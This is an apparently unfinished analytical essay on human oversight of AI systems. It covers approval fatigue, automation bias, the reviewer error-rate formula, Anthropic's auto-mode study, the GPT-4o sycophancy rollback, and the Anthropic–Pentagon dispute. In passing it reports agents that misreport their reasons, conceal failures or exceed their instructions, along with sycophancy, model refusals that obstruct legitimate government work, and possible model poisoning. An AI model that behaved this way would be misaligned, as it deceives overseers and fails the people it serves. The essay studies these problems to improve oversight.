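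Agents act faster than people can review. They also produce a lot to review: written reasoning, plans, choices of software tools and their settings, and messages between components. Some of this changes or disappears as the agent works. On a long task, the overseer also has to remember what the agent was supposed to do, what it has done and what it plans to do next. A mistake at an early step can spread through all the later ones.

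Looking only at the finished work is not a safe alternative. Suppose an agent spends three hours reorganising a company's files. The new folders may look perfect to a manager who doesn't know that the agent deleted a contract in the first ten minutes or copied private records to a public site. By the time she finds out, she may be unable to undo the damage.

The person watching an agent is often also its user, with her own work to finish. Many agents ask her permission before certain actions. After enough requests, she may stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They also describe experienced programmers who trust an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

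More transparency can add to this problem, because a complete record of everything an agent did would be too long for anyone to read in time. Mitchell and colleagues say that better logs and explanations are necessary but not enough. Opacity still does harm, because an overseer who cannot read the full record has to rely on the agent's own summary, and agents sometimes misreport their reasons or conceal failures.

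Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that watching AI systems weakens the judgment and skill the job needs. They describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve plans that merely sound good, developers treat the approvals as a sign of quality and train on them, and later agents produce plans that are even easier to approve without thought.

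Their point about speed and volume needs little further proof, since anyone can compare how fast an agent writes with how fast a person reads. The claim about lasting damage is less secure, because it relies partly on people's own reports of losing focus and on early studies of people writing essays with AI, and the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as people did to search engines, and reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its abilities are growing faster than people can adjust. This explains why adapting would be hard, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

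### Waiting for tools that are better than people

If people are poor at monitoring nearly reliable machines, organisations could stop relying on human monitors. A growing number of human-factors researchers reluctantly believe that, with few exceptions, organisations should use automated tools for high-stakes decisions only when the tools are clearly better than people.

The rule keeps organisations from using tools that are good but imperfect, because users defer to these tools and let their mistakes through. Users also defer to a tool that is much better than they are, but this does less harm than overruling it would. When a tool is obviously poor, users stay alert and catch its mistakes.

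An organisation can divide a decision into parts, automate the ones that a machine does almost perfectly, and leave people real work on the rest, so the tool need not be better at the whole job. New Zealand's accident compensation agency designed such a system in 2018 for its roughly two million claims a year. The software could accept a simple claim, such as one for stitches after a cut, but it passed difficult claims to staff and could not decline any. A mistaken acceptance would cost the agency some money, but the software could not wrongly turn away an injured person.

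The rule rightly stops a company from defending a mediocre tool by pointing to the employee who watches it, unless the company has measured how many errors that employee catches. But "clearly better than people" can be a low standard when the task is hard, and complacency stops mattering only when a tool is nearly perfect. In one comparison, software predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for legal experts.

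The rule also compares the tool with a person, when the practical choice is often between a person with the tool and a person without it. In a review of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports similar benefits from a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans health system. A hospital that waited until the software could outperform doctors by itself would miss growths in the meantime. (The benefit is not universal. In Norway, only the inexperienced doctors found more with AI.)

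A tool could even pass the test by making people worse. In the Polish centres, examinations with AI had a higher detection rate than those without it during the same months, so a comparison would have favoured the tool, but both rates were lower than the doctors' rate before it was introduced. If AI did cause the decline, a fair test needs a measurement of human performance from before people started using the tool, which a hospital cannot obtain afterwards.

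The rule is hardest to apply to agents. A scan tool does one task, and researchers can count its errors on thousands of scans. An agent may do a different task every day, and Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list, let alone test, all its possible sequences of actions in advance. An agent that usually does better work than an employee may in rare cases do something no employee would, such as wiping a database. An operator can't tell from an average score how often to expect that, and so still needs someone to watch the agent.

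## What does trust do to people's checking of an AI system?

People who trust an AI system tend to check it less. This can lead to *automation complacency*, in which people miss failures because they have stopped looking for them, and to *automation bias*, in which they favour the system's recommendation over other evidence, even when the other evidence is right. A radiologist is complacent if she barely glances at the scans her tool has marked as clear. She shows automation bias if she looks properly, sees what seems to be a bleed, and decides she must be mistaken because the tool found nothing.

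### Missed failures and wrong instructions

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both problems. In a simple flight simulation, eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. One group also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

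On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted them.

These students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it, putting its reliability at 81–82% when the true figure was 94%. Perhaps following an instruction took less effort than reading the gauges while steering. So warning people that a system makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it. But trust does seem to matter. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on people's tendency to become complacent, cites research in which people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively.

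People can also be wrong about how they would react. In one study, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut off an engine shut it off. The same pilots insisted in an interview that they would only have reduced the engine's power to idle.

Experts make these errors in their own field too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. The experiment does not show how often they would have been right without suggestions, and a product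 that is wrong on 12 cases out of 40 would be a poor one. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in healthcare, cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

People can still do better with automated help than without it. Skitka's students handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly with the aid and 83.68 without it. These scores alone don't show whether the students' checking of the aid achieved anything.

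### How good a check has to be

Suppose that an AI system's outputs are wrong at a rate *e*. A reviewer, who may be a user or an overseer, catches a share *d* of the wrong outputs and wrongly overrules a share *f* of the right ones. The errors that remain are the wrong outputs she missed and the right outputs she spoiled:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without her, the error rate would be e. She improves on that only if she removes more errors than she adds, which means that ed must be greater than (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives:

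d / f > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side is the number of right outputs for every wrong one. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, that number is 19, so the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

The table applies the formula to two imaginary reviewers. The weak one catches 13.6% of errors and wrongly overrules 3% of correct outputs. The strong one catches 80% and wrongly overrules 1%.

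| System's error rate | d/f needed | Error rate after weak review | Error rate after strong review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 19.7% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 19 | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 99 | 3.8% | 1.2% |

Out of 1,000 outputs from the system with a 5% error rate, 50 are wrong. The weak reviewer catches about seven of these but introduces errors into about 28 of the 950 correct outputs, which raises the total from 50 to about 72. The strong reviewer reduces the 50 errors to about 20, but even she slightly increases the number of errors from the best system. A reviewer who used to help can therefore start doing harm when a developer improves the system, even if she works the same way as before.

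Skitka's figures show the same calculation with real people. The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, so a student who simply obeyed it would have scored 88. The students who had it averaged 88.67. They avoided about 5.6 of the aid's 12 mistakes but got about five of the other 88 events wrong, so their own vigilance gained them less than one event in 100. (They probably did not choose to overrule the aid all five times. Some of these may have been slips while steering.)

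The formula assumes that a missed error and a wrongly overruled output do equal harm, which is often false. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm, the ratio the reviewer needs is *k* times smaller. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, the weak reviewer is worth having once a missed error does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong overruling. Missing a bleed does far more than four times the harm of taking a second look at a scan, so she is worth having in that case.

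It also assumes that the reviewer correctly fixes every error she catches. A doctor may rightly reject a tool's diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one. The table keeps d and f fixed as the system improves, but people tend to check a more reliable system less.

It is partly right to check a more reliable system less. In the standard signal-detection model, a higher threshold for overruling the system lowers f, the share of correct outputs overruled, proportionally more than it lowers d, the share of errors caught. This raises d/f, as a more reliable system requires. But a reviewer with ordinary sensitivity and perfectly calibrated trust would then catch few errors. With a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, people as sensitive as the teaching experts in Dong and colleagues' experiment could have reached the required ratio of 19 only by overruling about 0.2% of correct scores,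 and they would have caught about 4% of the errors.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of mistake in 2,784 people who checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. A reviewer may therefore not have a single d, even within one task.

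Some participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those with more favourable views missed more errors, while the sceptics rejected more correct figures, as would happen if the groups had different thresholds for calling a figure wrong. The sceptics were more accurate overall, and Beck and colleagues suggest taking attitudes into account when choosing reviewers. However, four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Suspicion improves accuracy when most outputs are wrong, but it could reduce accuracy with a system that is wrong 5% of the time.

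People's checking depended on effort as well as attitude. When people had to type in the correct number for each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

### A thousand testers and a dangerous command

The weak reviewer's 13.6% comes from an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users by default to approve actions such as running a command. In August 2026 Anthropic announced auto mode as the new default for many customers. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

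Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.) The researchers also ran the automated check on the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply these results:

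| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check caught 937, or 89%. Having testers review every command alongside the automated check would have stopped only six more than the check alone. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

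The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to worry about a destructive command than someone at work would. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random. If it did not, the testers who had seen 50 requests may have included a larger share of people who clicked through requests quickly.

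Anthropic was also testing its own product and publishing the results to justify a decision about it. The most important missing number is how often the testers and the automated check blocked safe commands in the same experiment, because a check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, does give such a figure. The version it describes wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had dangerously exceeded its instructions. That puts d/f at about 200, far above what the testers could have achieved unless they almost never refused a safe command. But 52 cases is a small sample, and the two figures come from different sets of actions. Anthropic says the check cannot replace careful human review where the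 stakes are high. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constantly asking people to approve actions does not keep them safe, but points out that the check would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Records of real use also suggest that people do not read permission requests closely. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of them. That rate alone is weak evidence, because nearly all the requests may be for safe commands, which even a perfect reviewer would approve. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan arrives before the work starts and describes it in terms users care about, whereas permission requests interrupt them dozens or hundreds of times. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they catch mistakes.

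Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar behaviour. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the agent's overreaching actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. Salerno and colleagues also found, in their own interviews and survey, that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

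Trust is not the only reason people approve actions without checking them properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command but not the command's effect on her files. Even a very suspicious user could not have judged those requests well, because she lacked sensitivity, the ability to tell harmful actions from safe ones.

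Developers who carefully review the code an AI agent writes don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. The survey relied on self-reports and cannot show what caused these habits, but its results don't support the idea that knowing about the risks makes people check more.

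### What experienced users do

Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent. A user can also let it work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows how the balance between the two changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

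Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users save their attention for the moments that need it. This could be better supervision, because a user who has stopped reading hundreds of routine requests has more time to notice the agent going in the wrong direction. Many mistakes in software can also be undone if she notices them a few minutes late. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API are irreversible.

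The same figures could also fit weaker supervision. Experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The two trends are averages over many sessions, so the users who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

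In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command. People seem to interrupt mostly to get the work done properly, so they may steer the agent well and still let dangerous actions through.

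Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and used no more safeguards than others did. If experienced users had only moved their attention elsewhere, those who gave agents more freedom should have made up for it with closer checks or stronger safeguards. The finding therefore favours the view that experienced users check less overall, though 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

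The approval and interruption rates don't measure d, the share of harmful actions that users stop. To choose between the two readings, researchers would need to identify the harmful actions in new and experienced users' sessions and count how many each group caught in time. Anthropic's August article comes closer to measuring this. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

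### Too little trust

People also make results worse by overruling systems that are better than they are. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) studied this in lie detection, at which people generally do no better than chance, in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. They gave 373 people short written accounts of experiences such as car accidents and operations, half of which contained lies. Each account came with a rating, on a scale from deceptive to truthful, that participants believed was from an AI lie detector. This system was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. Participants then rated each account themselves on the same scale.

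Loconte and colleagues scored the ratings by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen truthful account gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen deceptive one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The more accurate system scored 0.90 by itself, but people who had seen its ratings scored only 0.76. People with the less accurate system scored 0.57, which was not significantly better than the system's own 0.54.

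The participants' distrust was selective. On average, they moved the better system's rating 17 points out of 100 towards truthful when it rated an account as deceptive, but less than three points towards deceptive when it rated an account as truthful. The more confident the system was that an account was deceptive, the further they moved from its rating. A rating near the end of the scale leaves room to move in only one direction, which could explain part of this, but their adjustments did not grow in the same way when the system was confident that an account was truthful.

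Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless they have strong reason for suspicion, and that accusing someone of lying carries a social cost. Participants who thought they were better than the system also departed from it more. Reluctance to accuse can be reasonable, since a false accusation may do more harm than a missed lie, but it would not explain the fall in AUC. AUC depends only on how the ratings rank the accounts, so if people had raised every accusatory rating by a rule that preserved the order, it would have stayed at 0.90. It fell because their changes mixed up truthful and deceptive accounts that the system had separated.

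### People and AI together

Overreliance and underreliance both reduce what people gain from working with AI, and the overall effect of working with AI varies greatly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI system did alone, and the two did together.

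People and AI systems working together did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average conceals a sharp split. When people were better than the AI system at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI system was better, the combination did worse than the system alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same experimental design:

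| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI system was equally accurate on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust themselves or the system. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding which of the system's answers to reject. In the earlier formula, d/f is high for the bird task and low for the review task.

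The kind of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two most clearly when people had to choose between fixed options, which made up about 85% of the results. When people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did slightly better on average than the better of the two. That gain could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

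The main result may not justify removing people. The comparison is demanding because it uses whichever of the person or the system did better, while an organisation has to choose between them before it knows which that will be. The experiments also varied widely, and most were done in laboratory conditions that may not resemble real work. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. Only three experiments divided the task in advance between the person and the system, and they produced too few results to settle whether that works better.

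The experiments also predate most of today's AI systems. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with large language models, which found possible benefits on some tasks but considerable uncertainty. If the earlier pattern still holds, then as AI improves, human judgment will start to worsen results on more of the tasks where it now improves them, unless people also get better at recognising the system's mistakes.

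## Who can control a system that one company builds, another deploys and others use?

A reviewer who spots an AI system's mistake can reject that output but usually can't stop the system from repeating the mistake. That would require changing the model or the way an organisation has set it up, and different companies are often responsible for each. For example, a bank may build its customer chatbot on a language model it rents from a developer. The table shows how control is usually divided.

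| | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Training data, the model's internal values, its own test results and, if it hosts the model, some of what customers do with it | Training, updates and the refusals that training builds in |
| **Operator** | Its own instructions to the model, and usually its users' requests and the answers they get | Instructions, connected tools, an agent's permissions, and whether the service stays on |
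| **User** | Their own requests and the answers, and sometimes an agent's requests for approval | The wording of a request, the approvals they give, a few settings, and whether to leave |

An operator gives most of its instructions in a *system prompt*, text that the model receives before each user's request. The bank can use it to tell the chatbot not to give tax advice. The chatbot will mostly comply, but the prompt doesn't change the model's training.

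The division of control varies. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT and operates the chatbot, so it can change nearly everything in the first two rows. When a customer runs a model on its own secure network, the developer may have no information about how the customer uses it.

### Answering for someone else's model

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that her loan has no early-repayment fee when it does. She will complain to the bank, since she may not know which company trained the model. The bank can work around the fault by rewriting the chatbot's instructions, making it look up fees in a database, or switching it off. But the bank can't find out what in the model's training led to the false answer, and it can't retrain the model.

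Something similar happened at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit discussed below, the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's language model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A refusal that makes sense for an anonymous member of the public can obstruct a disease scientist's work, and the scientist's employer depends on the developer to tell the two users apart.

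Operators still have some control. The bank knows better than the developer what its customers ask, so it can test the model on those questions and learn where it fails, even without knowing how the model works. But the results may go out of date when the developer releases a new version.

### An update that users liked

Developers can misjudge their own models too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

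To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave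 no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI judges these tests by users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they use the chatbot. The results suggested that people liked the update. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

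OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

OpenAI began rolling out the update to users on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was well able to correct the model but did not recognise in time that it needed correcting.

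The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on users' ratings, which had also helped to shape the model. If people tend to reward agreement, both the training and the test will favor a model that is too agreeable. The staff testers were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles for how it should behave, so they could notice a problem that didn't show up in the ratings.

An individual user also had little chance of spotting the problem. Someone whose business plan gets a glowing review may reasonably think the plan is good. She would have to see the model praise bad plans too before she could tell that the praise is worthless. She also gives her thumbs-up within seconds, while the plan may take a year to fail. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

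Anyone who steers a model by its users' approval faces this danger. Approval is a good sign that people will keep using a chatbot, but a much weaker sign that they should rely on it. User feedback still helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days of the launch. OpenAI's mistake was to let approval outweigh a warning from people who were looking at something other than whether users liked the model.

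OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations.

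Giving more weight to testers' impressions can also delay good updates. The testers were right this time, but they may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI's account gives no figure for how often that happens, and without one, nobody can say how many good updates the new rule will delay for each bad one it stops.

### Settings that users can adjust

A company could let people say what they want rather than guess it from their ratings. *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm‑based services* (König, 2022) examines this idea for recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts for a social media feed. A feed designed to hold people's attention may favour posts that upset them, and users can't see what it is designed to do. With controls for negativity or variety, they could in principle correct the feed themselves.

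To use the controls well, a person has to translate her values into settings. She may want "a healthy mix of news" but not know how much polarising content that should include. König gives the simpler example of an assistant that looks for meeting requests in someone's email. It can miss fewer meetings if it raises more false alarms, or the reverse, and the user has to decide which error bothers her more. A radiologist makes the same trade-off when she sets her threshold for overruling a scan tool. A user who leaves the default setting alone accepts the trade-off that the company picked.

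König's main objection to this kind of control is that, to find the right settings, people must examine and measure themselves in terms that suit the machine, and they reveal more about themselves to companies that already profit from collecting such information. The companies still know far more about the system than users do.

Controls can also please people without giving them any power. König cites research in which even placebo controls increased users' satisfaction. Similarly, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became much more willing to use a model's forecasts when they could change them by a trivial amount. A company that judged its settings page by user satisfaction could therefore repeat OpenAI's mistake.

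König acknowledges that stating preferences precisely can be useful. In one project, people helped design an algorithm to share out donated food. They did this by scoring how much each criterion should count. Some noticed that they had been applying their own rules inconsistently, and the scoring helped them reconcile their beliefs.

The objection about self-measurement seems weaker for chatbots, because a user can write "be blunt with me". But she still can't tell how reliably the model will follow that instruction, or whether its blunt answers will be more accurate than its flattering ones.

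The system could also learn a person's values by watching what she does. König warns that such a system might get better at satisfying desires that she would rather resist. Three years later, the GPT-4o update did roughly this with flattery, which a person can enjoy and reward with a thumbs-up while still wishing that her adviser would tell her the truth.

### The Pentagon and its supplier

Even a very powerful operator can depend on the developer of the AI system it uses. In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which was already using Claude, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but continued to prohibit lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance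 AI makes possible. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that no other supplier would ever hold a veto over the department.

Anthropic refused to meet the department's demands by the deadline of 27 February 2026. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of defence work. The department made the designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

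Emil Michael, the official who wrote the department's risk assessment, warned that it would be operating a "black box" under a hostile company's control. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government produced no evidence of how the company could do this. According to the California court, nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems, or see what staff ask it. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. (Much of this came from a statement by an Anthropic executive, which the government did not rebut.)

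The government then fell back on the narrower concern that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, one deliberately trained to misbehave. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with that of other models and people. These tests can reveal common faults but could miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

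On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech and denied it a fair process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its case rested on distrust of a company that had publicly criticised it. The statute in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and the court held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The court also doubted that the department's fear was sincere, because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

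The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled the opposite way on the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested, and that a recent dispute about a military operation overseas had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI.

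The wording of the laws may explain part of the disagreement. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a system, and does not mention an adversary. But *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She had called the department's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

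Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Joel Thayer had also filed a brief supporting the department in the appeal.

The appeals ruling remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

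The majority identified a weakness in the operator's position. Even if nobody outside can reach a model, it may still refuse a task because of how its developer trained it, and the operator may discover this at a bad moment. But this could happen with any developer's model, including one from a company that has accepted "all lawful uses". Accepting that term does not remove refusals from a model, and the company may not know about all of them.

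Anthropic's stated intentions set it apart. A customer that can't inspect a model has to rely on trust, like the managers Mayer and colleagues describe who cannot watch their staff. Such a customer can reasonably care about its supplier's aims and buy elsewhere if it dislikes them. The California court agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Leaving was slow even for the Pentagon, which gave its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

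A supplier's restrictions can also protect people outside the contract, such as Americans who might come under surveillance. These people are neither users nor operators of Claude and have no say in its settings. Whether a private company should be the one to protect them is a political question that technical control over the model does not settle.

### Would open weights solve the problem?

An operator can avoid some of this dependence by choosing an *open-weight* model. The developer publishes the model's weights, the internal values that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. An operator running its own copy can keep the same version for as long as it likes, and the developer can't cut off its access or see its data. The operator can also retrain the model to remove unwanted refusals, examine its internal activity, or give an outside evaluator full access.

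These are real gains in control, but they do not make the model understandable. Burrell identifies three sources of opacity: secrecy, people's lack of technical skill, and the scale of the model. Publishing the weights removes only part of the secrecy, because the developer may still keep its training data private, and it leaves the other two sources in place.

Open weights would therefore do little to address the Pentagon's remaining worry. The department already had a copy of Claude that Anthropic could not reach, and it still feared what the company might train into the next one. A developer can also poison a model before publishing its weights. The operator could look for signs of poisoning in the model's internals as well as its behaviour, but it might still miss them.

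Retraining is also hard to get right. In April 2025 OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked good and got a model it did not want, even though it had the model's weights and training data, a large staff and feedback from a vast number of users. An operator that retrains an open-weight model faces the same risk, usually with fewer people and fewer tests. For instance, a hospital that trains a model to stop refusing to discuss drug doses might also make it less cautious about other things, and not notice unless it checked.

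Open weights also make mistakes harder to undo. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day because it ran the model itself. A developer can't recall copies that other organisations have downloaded, so each operator has to hear about the fault and fix it. Open weights let operators remove unwanted refusals, but they also let people remove a model's safeguards in order to do harm.

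An open-weight model probably suits an operator that has its own engineers and a narrow task on which it can measure errors. A small clinic would most likely have to pay a contractor to run and adjust the model, and would then depend on the contractor instead of the developer. Either way, the published weights give the patients and customers who use the system no control unless the operator gives them some.

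## Do explanations help people decide when to overrule an AI system?

Many researchers and lawmakers hope that explanations will help users decide which of an AI system's outputs to reject. An explanation that only makes people trust the system more will raise their threshold for overruling it. To help them decide which outputs to overrule, an explanation has to raise their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

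### Five kinds of explanation

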